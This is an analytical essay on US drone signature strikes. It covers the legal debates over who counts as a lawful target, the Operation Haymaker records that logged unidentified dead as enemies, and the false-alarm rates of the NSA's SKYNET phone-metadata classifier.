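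The hard cases are people who prepare for violence without committing any. Melzer treats a recruit whom a group has trained and equipped to fight continuously as having a combat function even before his first hostile act. The experts at the ICRC's meetings generally agreed that workers in a munitions factory are civilians who merely build up a party's capacity to do harm. They disagreed about people who make bombs for an armed group, and some thought a bomb-maker has a combat function if he supplies a skill the group could not otherwise get. Heller avoids that dispute by classing the bomb as the target, which gives a basis for attacking the bomb-maker while he is handling it but not at other times.

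Connolly recounts a similar argument about Islamic State camps that trained recruits for attacks in Europe. The lawyer Elvina Pothelet concluded that a man training for a suicide mission probably had no continuous combat function under the guidance, because he would fight only once, and that his training was not yet direct participation. Charles Dunlap replied that states do not in practice sort trainees by their future missions. Pothelet's reading follows the text closely, but military lawyers understandably find the guidance too narrow when it protects someone preparing a massacre and leaves an ordinary infantry recruit open to attack.

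Critics also object that the guidance favours irregular groups. An army's recruiters and trainers wear uniforms and are lawful targets, while an armed group's recruiters remain civilians. The Federalist Society's *The Use of Drones and Targeted Killing* notes that the guidance would not allow attacks on support personnel. It adds that the United States had not announced its own reading of "continuous combat function", and considers one that would include recruiters and military trainers.

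An army cook is a lawful target partly because he belongs to the armed forces and wears a uniform that marks him as a member. When an armed group's members wear no uniform, an attacker has to decide whether a man carrying rice to a compound is the group's cook or a shopkeeper. The guidance protects both from attack, so mistaking one for the other does not get the man killed.

A broader definition also makes weak signs seem more accurate. Suppose ten men regularly visit a compound. Three fight for the group, three recruit for it or supply its food, and four are neighbours. Under the Red Cross definition, a visitor has a three in ten chance of being a lawful target. If the definition expands to include everyone who works for the group, the chance rises to six in ten, even though the evidence about the men is the same.

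Choo (2025) thinks the guidance has already done damage in the other direction, because the United States applied the idea of a continuous combat function to suspicious gatherings and so widened the principle of distinction "to an indefensible point". This criticism is stronger against US practice than against Melzer's text, which requires evidence of a person's role. Heller doubted that the United States even tried to distinguish members of armed groups from civilians who had taken part in an attack. That distinction determines how long a sign can justify a strike. If a crew films a man burying a roadside bomb on Tuesday, it may attack him then. To attack him at home on Friday, it needs evidence that he has a lasting combat role or is preparing another hostile act.

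### Doubt, and the two versions of the US manual

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The treaty's drafters deliberately chose this wording to replace "presumed", which they had used in an earlier text. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, recount this change in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) and conclude that the drafters wanted a practical instruction for soldiers instead of a courtroom rule with burdens of proof. On their reading, the rule applies only where there is real doubt, so it does not cover someone firing a machine gun.

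The Protocol governs international armed conflicts, and the United States was fighting armed groups. Its obligations therefore depended on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules include the presumption. The ICRC's study of customary law does not list it as a rule, though its commentary is favourable to it. The Intercept pointed out that Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College called Article 50 "generally deemed reflective of customary international law". Schmitt, who was on the military's side of the argument, conceded this while criticising the ICRC's guidance as too strict.

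The Defense Department took the opposite view in its first department-wide law-of-war manual, published in June 2015. Its lawyers wrote that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" in customary law. They argued that a presumption would require more certainty than is possible in war and would reward enemies who hide among civilians. But the manual prohibited attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status, and required commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had.

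In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department noted in a footnote that the presumption does not bring complex rules of evidence into combat. It also added a section on the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

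| | 2015 manual | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No presumption either way | The person is protected |
| When an attack is barred | The grounds are hypothetical or speculative | The information does not indicate a military objective |
| Standard of judgement | Good faith, on available information | Good faith, on available information |

Suppose a crew sees five men leave a compound that militants sometimes use. The visit is a fact, so under the 2015 text a commander could argue that the grounds for attack were more than speculation. Under the 2023 text, the commander has to explain what the visit indicates about these five men. The revision makes it harder to justify a strike on association alone, but "indicates" is vague, and the manual attaches no level of probability to it. A commander who sincerely believed that only militants used the compound could reach the same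 decision under either version.

Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far because, unlike the treaty, it does not limit the presumption to cases of doubt. They fear that it will make troops hesitate. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, agrees that the legal change is significant but finds that it creates confusion about implementation. Hegseth has since ended the civilian-protection programme whose staff might have resolved that confusion. He did so against the advice of senior officers, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, but the programme may be partially restored.

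### The case for judging conduct

The best legal argument for signature strikes starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict has never required an attacker to know the target's name. *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (Common Dreams, 2013) quotes Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer, as saying that an attacker needs only "reasonable grounds for determining that the target is part of the enemy force". Jelena Pejic, quoted by Connolly, says the label "signature strike" is misleading because it implies that identity is the test. The attacker must instead have sufficient evidence that the target has a combat function or is directly participating in hostilities.

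Conduct can also be better evidence than identity. A man firing a mortar is a lawful target whoever he is, while an identification may itself rest on a proxy. In September 2010, NATO-led forces announced that an air strike in the Afghan province of Takhar had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official, and nine other militants. Kate Clark, investigating for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that the strike had killed Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, and nine campaign workers. The special forces had been following a phone. Clark was told, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones." The military insisted that it had killed the right man.

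Identifying a target by name does not guarantee that a strike will kill few people. The charity Reprieve alleged that attempts to kill 41 named men had killed some 1,147 people. Reprieve campaigns against the strikes, and its figure includes everyone killed, not only civilians.

The legal case for striking on observable signs is strongest when the behaviour is itself an attack and the crew can see it happening. It weakens with each inference needed to connect the sign to the fighting. Daskal acknowledged that membership is much harder to determine when the enemy is clandestine.

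Gary Solis, another scholar of the law of war, sets a stricter standard. He argues that an attacker who does not know the target's name cannot satisfy the rule of distinction without independent intelligence confirming the target's status, or some way of checking the results on the ground or the reliability of the signature. That seems too demanding for a crew watching men fire a mortar, but it is a sensible minimum for a crew watching a meeting, because video alone cannot show what any of the guests does for the group.

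Heller doubted that the United States usually had such confirmation. Establishing a man's role requires tracking him over time, along with intercepts and human sources. But most signature strikes killed low- and middle-level militants in areas where human sources were scarce, and agencies were unlikely to put that much effort into tracking such men. Heller was probably too pessimistic about intercepts, since the National Security Agency collected phone records from Pakistan on a large scale. But a record of who called whom is much better evidence of whom a man associated with than of whether he fought.

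A legally adequate sign does not protect civilians if the attacker gets the location wrong. The December 2009 strike in Yemen that killed two neighbouring families was aimed at an alleged al-Qaeda training camp, which falls in Heller's adequate category. Kebriaei, a lawyer who has represented relatives of Americans killed by drones, says 41 members of the families died, half of them children. A Yemeni parliamentary committee blamed errors in the coordinates and in determining the location.

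### Outside an armed conflict

All of this assumes that the law of armed conflict applies. Outside armed conflict, a state's use of force is governed by human rights law, which is much stricter. Davis and colleagues divide the decision into steps that a government must take in order. It first needs a basis in the United Nations Charter for using force in another country, such as self-defence or that country's consent. It must then determine whether there is an armed conflict, which depends on how intense and prolonged the violence is and how organised the armed group is. The answer determines which rules protect the person it is considering targeting.

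In an armed conflict, a person can lawfully be targeted for belonging to the fighting part of an enemy group, but under human rights law, killing is lawful only if it is needed to protect life and no non-lethal alternative would work. *Lethal sterility* states the view, common among critics of the drone campaign, that killing suspects outside recognised battlefields without first trying to detain them violates human rights law.

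The difference reverses many of Heller's conclusions. A camp full of recruits is a lawful target in an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, the attacker would have to show that killing the recruits now was the only way to save lives, which is difficult if their first attack is months away. A strike on a man driving a bomb towards a market could meet this stricter test. In the draft abstract, published on Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller concluded that most signature strikes permitted in war would violate human rights law, "though certainly not all".

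The United States has long held that its main human rights treaty obligations do not apply abroad and that the law of armed conflict governs these strikes. The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes* argues that an armed conflict with al-Qaeda permits attacks on its members wherever they are. Connolly disagrees, arguing that violence in most of the places concerned was never intense enough to count as armed conflict and that al-Qaeda's affiliates were too loosely connected to count as one organised group. The US position is more plausible for Pakistan's tribal areas in 2010, when there were about 120 strikes, than for an isolated attack in a country with little other fighting. Davis and colleagues note that even where local militants are at war with their own government, another state does not become a party to that conflict just because it wants to intervene.

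### One list, several places

Carrying a rifle shows how the value of a sign can change even when the law stays the same. Imagine two districts in the same war, each with 100 men on the road, of whom 10 are fighters. In both, 9 of the 10 fighters carry rifles. In the first district, 9 of the 90 civilians also do, so 18 men are armed and half of them are fighters. In the second, 81 of the 90 civilians carry rifles. Now 90 men are armed, and only 9 of them, or 10 percent, are fighters. The general relation is:

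odds that an armed man is a fighter = (fighters ÷ civilians) × (share of fighters armed ÷ share of civilians armed)

In the second district, fighters and civilians are equally likely to carry rifles, so the last term equals one. The crew learns nothing from seeing a rifle beyond what it already knew from the number of fighters in the area. Even in the first district, a man with a rifle is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, so the crew would need further evidence, such as seeing him join others in an ambush position or hearing him receive orders.

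Heller also concludes, without using numbers, that carrying a weapon does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Similarly, a "rest area" is a lawful target if it is a barracks, but not if it is a family house that occasionally lodges fighters. Where custom obliges families to take in armed travellers, overnight visits by militants would be poor evidence that a house is a barracks.

A fixed list of features that justifies strikes in one region does not therefore justify them in another. Cameras and software may detect a feature in the same way in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, but the share of civilians who display it differs, and the applicable law may differ too. Adding a second feature does not necessarily help. Rifles and pickup trucks are both common among rural tribesmen, so treating them as independent confirmation would count much the same fact twice. Whoever approves the list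 needs to ask how often ordinary people in each place show the same combination of features.

In discussing the 2023 manual, Nasu and Watts ask whether a higher command can rebut the presumption of civilian status on behalf of the soldiers who will fire. The question bears directly on such lists, because an approved signature comes close to doing that in advance. Headquarters decides that a certain pattern indicates a fighter, and the crew only has to find the pattern. That could be defensible if headquarters has good local evidence and the crew remains free to notice what does not fit, such as children in the truck. But if the list came from another region, nobody may have judged whether the pattern indicates a fighter where the crew is operating.

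## Operation Haymaker: recording the unknown dead as enemies

To learn whether the signs it uses to identify fighters are reliable, an armed force has to find out who its strikes killed. Classified slides about Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how the people running its strikes recorded the dead. The Intercept published the slides in October 2015 as part of a leak it called the Drone Papers.

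The Drone Papers comprise only four documents, one of them a shorter version of another, as Klein (2015) pointed out in *A Response to the "Drone Papers"*. Two are versions of a study of drone operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The Pentagon's Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Task Force wrote the study and circulated it in early 2013, according to The Intercept. The others are the Haymaker slides, which cover January 2012 to February 2013, and a watchlist that links phones to named people. The Intercept describes the Haymaker slides as intelligence community documents and names no author.

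The study of Yemen and Somalia gives no total for strikes or deaths and no figure for civilian casualties. The Haymaker slides count the dead but give little information about who most of them were. The leaked material mentions civilian casualties explicitly only once, in a chart for special operations across Afghanistan. The chart lists 14 civilian casualty "events" in the year to September 2012, and one event can involve several deaths.

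The documents are almost certainly genuine. In 2021 a US court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter classified documents that the reporter's outlet then published, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*. Government filings strongly implied that the outlet was The Intercept, which does not comment on its sources. The *Indictment* (2019) against Hale states that he worked for a special operations task force at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan from March to August 2012, a period that included some of Haymaker's busiest months. But the slides came without explanation, and much of what the public knows about their labels comes from one anonymous source.

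### The figures and their dates

Haymaker's forces hunted al-Qaeda and Taliban members in Kunar and Nuristan provinces. The source told The Intercept that every mission began with one particular person to find, so the strikes were at least nominally personality strikes. The military called killing or capturing that person a "jackpot". The table gives the figures from The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, with dates for the shorter period from Jurecic's (2015) *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"*.

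| | Raids, May–September 2012 | Air strikes, May–September 2012 | Air strikes, January 2012–February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 | not given |
| People killed | 2 | 155 | 219 |
| People captured | 61 | none listed | none listed |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 | about 35 |

The slide lists 19 jackpots, meaning intended targets killed, and 155 dead from May to September 2012. It is unclear from the slide whether the 155 include the jackpots. If they do, 88 percent of the dead were not the intended targets, which is the source of the claim that nine out of ten people killed were someone else. If they do not, 174 people died and the share rises to 89 percent.

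The claim does not hold for the whole campaign. Over the full 14 months, about 84 percent of the dead were not the intended targets. The nine months outside the five-month period account for 64 deaths and about 16 jackpots, so roughly three in four of the dead in those months were not the targets, a noticeably lower share than in the summer.

The slides also include what looks like a success rate, the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions. It was 70 percent for air strikes and 48 percent for raids. A strike would count as one success whether it killed only its target or nine other people as well. By this measure the air strikes did better than the raids, although the strikes killed 155 people and the raids killed two.

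Even a jackpot shows only that the attackers got someone on their list. According to one slide about the district of Waygal, most of the targets there were already on a targeting list or "easily could be". The lists could also be wrong. Early in the war, a business rival falsely accused Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, of being a militant. US forces bombed his home, killing several of his relatives, and he later became an insurgent leader. The campaign's own slides rated the loss of important al-Qaeda members in the region as "marginal" and put the strikes' yield at one al-Qaeda target a year.

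### "Enemy killed in action"

The slides list the people killed in the air strikes as EKIA, "enemy killed in action", whether or not the military had identified them. The slides also include photographs of 24 dead men with the same label.

According to the source, removing the label required evidence that the dead person was not a military-age male, or that he was one but was not an unlawful combatant. Without such evidence, the source said, "there is no question", and the person stayed recorded as an enemy. He thought the unnamed dead in Haymaker were mostly groups of men or teenage boys, though he conceded that women and children could be given the label too.

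Jurecic thinks this confirms the counting rule that the New York Times reported in 2012. The slides show the military applying the label to people who were not its targets, but the claim that the dead were presumed enemies until proven otherwise rests on the source's word. In a 2021 letter to the court, quoted by The Intercept (2021), Hale also wrote that where civilians might have been present, the dead were "nearly always" designated enemies "unless proven otherwise". If Hale was also the anonymous source, his letter does not independently confirm the earlier account.

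The practice apparently extended beyond Afghanistan. In April 2012 a strike in Yemen missed a suspected al-Qaeda member and killed two other people, whom the Pentagon study lists as enemies.

Evidence sometimes emerges that people recorded as enemies were civilians. In July 2008, in Deh Bala in eastern Afghanistan, US aircraft attacked a group of people walking to a wedding. A military spokesman denied that the attack had harmed anyone except combatants. Villagers found and identified the bodies, and a US inquiry then confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. If the dead had been a few men travelling alone, with no wedding party expecting them, the spokesman's account might well have gone uncorrected.

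The military could also apply the label before it knew whom it had killed. In October 2012 US Central Command drew up a request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Kunar, with confidence rated between nine and ten out of ten. In early November a drone crew matched a man on video to signals linked to Munib and killed him. The strike summary listed one enemy killed in action, with the jackpot still "pending" confirmation. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the previous day. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike, or the drone had killed another man, whom the summary had already recorded as an enemy.

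### How a phone came to stand for its owner

The crew had linked the man on their screen to Munib through electronic signals, which in many strikes came from a phone. Analysts first attributed a "selector", such as a phone number, to a named person. A drone carrying a device called GILGAMESH then imitated a mobile phone mast, so that the phone connected to it and revealed the position of its SIM card. Camera operators looked for someone at that position. According to a British intelligence document on Afghanistan, described in The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, operators could watch people leave a building and check whether the signal moved with them. Clothing or gait could support the match. After the missile hit, the aircraft stayed so that operators could check whether the phone had gone dead.

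Most of these steps test whether the man on the screen is carrying the phone, but do little to test whether the phone belongs to the person on the list. If analysts had attributed the number to the wrong man, a crew could follow him without error and kill him, and his phone going silent would look like success. Operators had separate terms for the two outcomes, according to The Intercept's glossary of the leaked documents: a "touchdown" meant that a strike or raid had neutralised the phone, and a "jackpot" meant that they had got the person.

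The source told The Intercept that analysts misattributed selectors in a "stunning" number of cases, and sometimes found out months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". A former drone operator for the military's Joint Special Operations Command, quoted by Democracy Now!, said of its targets that "we're going after their phones" in the hope that the right man was holding them. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, also thought that the military relied far too much on signals. He said that an analyst who intercepts a call from a wanted man has really "intercepted the phone" and needs other evidence that the man is there.

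A suspect's past can make a wrong attribution more believable. Zabet Amanullah, the election agent who died in the Takhar strike, had once been a Taliban commander but had laid down his arms in 2001, as Clark recounts in *The Takhar attack*.

A phone could also bring suspicion on the people near it. In his letter, Hale described the first strike he saw, on men brewing tea around a campfire in Paktika, a province outside the Haymaker area. One man was a suspected Taliban member because of the phone in his pocket. The others fell under suspicion because they were armed, of military age and sitting with him, which served as proxies in place of any knowledge about them.

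The Pentagon study described the capacity to collect signals intelligence in Yemen and Somalia as "poor" and "limited", yet signals supplied more than half of the intelligence on targets, much of it from foreign governments. Analysts received 50 reports of mobile phone data a month from Yemen and 160 from Somalia, compared with 8,900 from Afghanistan. The task force had an interest in describing shortages, since the military wanted more drones, bases and eavesdropping equipment. It treated the shortages mainly as an obstacle to efficient operations and paid little attention to the chance of killing the wrong person.

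These findings do not apply directly to Haymaker, which had far more phone data and also had informants on the ground. The Intercept suggested that the share of unintended dead might be much higher in Yemen and Somalia, where the data were thin. That is possible, but Jurecic notes that crews there often held their fire because they could not identify the target. Poor data may therefore have reduced the number of strikes as well as their accuracy.

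The study's finding that "kill operations significantly reduce the intelligence available" does apply wherever nobody reaches the site afterwards. It refers to the loss of documents, phones and interrogations that help to find the next target, but these would also help to establish who the dead were. After a raid, soldiers are at the scene and can question prisoners, whereas after a drone strike the military often has only video of a damaged building and people collecting remains.

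### One hundred dead, seventy of them unknown

Suppose a campaign kills 100 people. Investigators identify 20 as intended targets and 10 as civilians, and cannot find out who the other 70 were. If the military records the unknown as enemies, its accuracy looks excellent:

recorded accuracy = (20 + 70) ÷ 100 = 90 percent

As with the ten dead in the earlier example, the evidence supports only a range, from 20 percent if all 70 were civilians to 90 percent if all were fighters. Estimating 20 percent by counting all 70 as civilians would be as unjustified as estimating 90 percent by counting them all as fighters, because the legal presumption of civilian status does not establish whether a dead person was a civilian.

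Suppose that investigators identify ten of the unknown dead as six fighters and four civilians. The range narrows to between 26 and 86 percent, and the recorded accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent. If all ten had been fighters, it would have stayed at 90. New evidence about the unknown dead can therefore lower the recorded accuracy but never raise it, so a force keeps that figure as high as possible by not investigating them.

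The records also can't be used to tell a good targeting method from a bad one. For example, strikes in two hypothetical valleys might each kill 20 targets, 10 civilians and 70 unidentified people. In the first valley, crews attack only men they have seen firing weapons, and 65 of the unidentified dead are fighters. In the second, crews attack any group of men around a listed phone, and 15 of the unidentified dead are fighters. Targets and other fighters make up 85 percent of the dead in the first valley and 35 percent in the second, but the records show 90 percent for both because they count all the unidentified dead as enemies. Anyone who later used these records as ground truth to train analysts or software would conclude that the two methods worked equally well.

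The range is even wider for Haymaker's air strikes between May and September 2012. The table lists 155 enemies killed, 19 jackpots and no civilians. If the 155 include the jackpots, and all the jackpots were lawful targets, then between 12 and 100 percent of the dead were lawful targets.

### Unintended does not mean civilian

The military has not narrowed that range. The US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to answer The Intercept's questions because the campaign was still classified. The Pentagon said it did not comment on the details of classified reports, and the White House declined to comment. In 2016 the Obama administration estimated that counterterrorism strikes had killed 64 to 116 civilians, but the estimate excluded Afghanistan.

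The main doubt about the nine-in-ten figure is what it means. Jurecic objects that an unidentified combatant is very different from a non-combatant. If a missile hits a Taliban commander's convoy, the other men in it are probably fighters too, even if nobody knows their names, and they may be lawful targets. Hale blurred this distinction at his sentencing when he said that "sometimes nine out of 10 people killed are innocent" (The Intercept, 2021). The Haymaker figures do not support that statement, because they show only how many of the dead were not the mission's intended target.

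Jurecic's argument, like the officials' defence of the counting rule, is weaker for people in a house than for men in an armed convoy. It also depends on the target having been there. If each mission had one target, as the source said, 19 jackpots in 27 strikes leave eight strikes with no confirmed hit. Some of those targets may have escaped or died unrecognised, but others may never have been present, in which case the people killed had not been with the wanted man.

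Klein's defence of the programme does not settle the matter either, since it relies on a review process used for Yemen and Somalia, not for Haymaker. He found the documents reassuring because they describe a slow, individual review of each proposed target. Approval took 58 days on average once he excluded the longest case, and officials rejected four of 24 proposals. But the review examined only the proposed target, and could not have covered people who happened to be nearby when the missile hit.

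Other evidence makes it unlikely that all the unnamed dead were fighters. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, found that drone strikes there were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. US records also show condolence payments in Kunar for 27 deaths, including at least four children, in fiscal years 2011 to 2013. Neither source gives a civilian death rate for Haymaker, because Lewis's finding covers a wider set of operations and the payment records do not link the deaths to the campaign.

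The raids might have provided a better test of Jurecic's assumption about companions, because interrogators could find out who the captured people were. Between May and September 2012, the raids captured 48 people who were not the intended targets. If nearly all of them proved to be fighters, the assumption would be much more plausible, although commanders may have chosen raids for different kinds of places. The Intercept's account of the slides doesn't include how many were fighters.

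## SKYNET: scoring 55 million phones in Pakistan

In a project called SKYNET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched the phone records of much of Pakistan for people it did not yet suspect. In Operation Haymaker, by contrast, analysts started with a wanted man and tried to find his phone.

The public knows about SKYNET mainly from two slide presentations that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. One of them, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes a test of the software and gives its error rates, which leaked documents about targeting rarely include. Its 20 slides, from June 2012, describe the results as preliminary.

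### Looking for couriers

The analysts wanted to find couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. A leader in hiding can avoid phones, but his courier may still use one. The Intercept notes that the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking a courier through calling patterns. The slides date from about a year after US forces killed bin Laden.

Analysts usually search phone records by call chaining, which means starting from a known number and following its calls to other numbers. A careful courier can defeat this by using a phone that never contacts anyone under suspicion. The NSA's analysts therefore asked whether other phones "behave similarly" to a handful of known courier phones, and deliberately did not chain calls from those phones. This gave them a chance of finding couriers with no visible link to the network, but they lost the evidence that a link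 provides. Even a call to a known courier, though weak evidence, connects a person to al-Qaeda in a way that a similar travel routine does not.

The analysts had metadata for about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and in no other country except Afghanistan. Metadata records which number called which, when, and through which mast, but not what anyone said. The analysts computed 80 features for each phone, covering its user's daily routine, social network and travel. For example, they counted the masts each phone had used and found that couriers travelled more than typical Pakistanis.

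The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the companion presentation, which describes the signs in plainer terms. One question was who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. Other signs were phones that only received calls or were often off, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and visits to airports. A courier might do all of these things to avoid detection, but a trader may also go to Lahore every month, and someone short of money may wait for others to call him.

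The same presentation explains how analysts could extend a search. They looked for "sidekicks" who travelled with a possible courier and for phones near the same mast at the time of a possible meeting, then repeated the search with the phones they found. With each repetition, the search reached people whose only connection was to an unconfirmed suspect.

### A test with seven courier phones

The analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that they believed belonged to couriers. Press accounts often call these seven known terrorists, but it is unclear from the slides whether each pair belonged to a different person. For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This assumption introduced little error, because if 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include 0.18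 of them on average.

The test worked as follows:

1. Set aside one of the seven courier phones.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones.
3. Score the phone left out, to see whether the classifier can find it.
4. Repeat this for each of the seven.
5. Set the threshold so that the classifier misses half of the courier phones, and count how many of the random phones score above it.

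The last step gives the false positive rate, which the analysts call the "false alarm rate," at a 50 percent miss rate.

The analysts' first classifier averaged the features of the known courier phones and looked for other phones close to that average. Early trials had error rates of 10 to 20 percent. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The set of couriers was the same, so the early figures partly reflected an easier comparison group.

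The analysts then tried a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. A decision tree classifies a phone as a courier's or not through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it used more than 30 masts last month and then whether it made fewer than two calls a day. A single tree trained on six couriers will probably fit coincidences, such as a trip that three of them happened to make in the same week. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the phones, and its questions are chosen from random subsets of the features. Averaging the trees reduces the effect of any one tree's coincidences. If 80 out of 100 trees classify a phone as a courier's, its score is 0.8.

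The random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent. The analysts then cut the rate to 0.008 percent by adding more courier phones to the training data. The table gives the slides' results and the number of false alarms each rate would produce among 55 million phones. The last column shows how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA already had under surveillance.

| Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | False alarms among 55 million | Already under surveillance in top 500 |
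|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The extra phones came from intelligence reports. The analysts searched for reports containing the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides describe these phones only as training data, so the analysts probably still tested the classifier on the original seven. If so, the extra phones did help it find known couriers. But they also loosened the definition of a courier, because a number in a report containing that word may not belong to one. And since the analysts chose phones partly for their travel, the classifier could learn to find people whose travel looked interesting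 to analysts, whether or not they carried messages.

Both error rates come from very small counts. A rate of 0.008 percent means eight false alarms among 100,000 phones. The miss rate is less certain still, because it depends on seven phones. If the classifier found four of them, it could plausibly find anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent of all couriers. The improved version did slightly worse than the original random forest on another of the slides' measures, which is highest when a courier phone is at the very top of the ranking.

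The analysts took the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign that they were "on the right track". That number is about 33 times what chance would produce, so the classifier was clearly picking up something that interested the NSA, though not necessarily couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". It is also unclear whether the analysts had removed the extra training phones before counting. The NSA might well have been watching numbers that appeared in its own reports.

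The other 479 phones were not under surveillance, and a later slide presents "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as discoveries. If phones under surveillance count as confirmation of the method and all others count as discoveries, no phone in the top 500 can count as a mistake. Surveillance would also become a worse measure each time the analysts reused it, since any phone they put under surveillance because of its score would count as a success in the next test.

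### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

Some press reports confused the two false alarm rates. SiliconANGLE (2016), for example, paired the 0.008 percent rate with a figure of up to 99,000 people wrongly flagged, which is more than 20 times too many for that rate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly pairs the 99,000 with the 0.18 percent rate.

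The correct figure of 4,400 is still large compared with any likely number of couriers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many there were, but suppose there were 100. At a 50 percent miss rate, the improved classifier finds 50 of them:

precision = couriers flagged ÷ all phones flagged = 50 ÷ (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1 percent

With the improved version, about 99 of every 100 flagged phones would belong to someone who wasn't a courier. With the original random forest, about one in 2,000 flagged phones would belong to a courier, a precision of 0.05 percent. Precision also depends heavily on how many couriers there are. The improved version's precision would rise to about 10 percent with 1,000 couriers and fall to about 0.1 percent with 10.

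The classifier could still be useful for deciding which phones to examine next. The chance that a phone belongs to one of the 100 couriers is 1 in 550,000 for a random phone and 1 in 89 for a flagged one. But someone using the flags to decide whom to attack would be wrong 88 times out of 89. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, point out that a false positive rate of 0.008 percent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, where a mistake means someone misses an email.

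A higher threshold would give a shorter and probably more precise list, and the analysts examined the top 500 phones. But if the classifier found 50 couriers, it could raise only 50 false alarms among 55 million phones, fewer than one in a million, for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to establish a rate that low, because it would probably show no false alarms even if the true rate were several times higher.

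Requiring many suspicious signs at once often does not prevent false alerts, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. In a system that checks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching, the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the chance is about 0.02 percent, and a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false alerts.

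Pollanen's model counts matches, whereas SKYNET's random forest learns which combinations matter, so the model's figures do not apply to SKYNET. The model also treats a system as unreliable once it is almost certain to flag even one innocent person, a standard that hardly any mass screening could meet. It is more useful for showing how unusual habits can raise an innocent person's chance of being flagged. In the example, an innocent person matches five attributes by chance on average, but someone whose way of life produces an average of ten chance matches is about 370 times as likely to reach 15.

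SKYNET would have wrongly flagged frequent long-distance travellers, such as lorry drivers, traders and reporters, much more often than its published false-alarm rate suggests. That rate, 0.008 percent, is an average over random phones, most of which presumably belonged to people who seldom travelled far. If frequent long-distance travellers owned 1 percent of the phones and accounted for all the false alarms, the rate among them would be 0.8 percent, a hundred times the average.

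### The score of an Al Jazeera journalist

One slide ranks phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him, by name, a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Hosni and Vulpiani write that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being a courier, but the slide ranks the phone first only among those that had made that journey.

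Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. Al-Qaeda also used him to reach the public. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him an audio cassette of bin Laden, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that do not talk to each other.

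A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them or their associates, often at short notice, and then return to the city where he works. His sources may contact him first and change their numbers often. A courier travels between the same places and deals with people who take the same precautions. Phone records can show that the two men made similar journeys and received similar calls, but not whether either was conducting an interview or collecting orders. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could deter reporters in Pakistan, where interviewing militants is routine.

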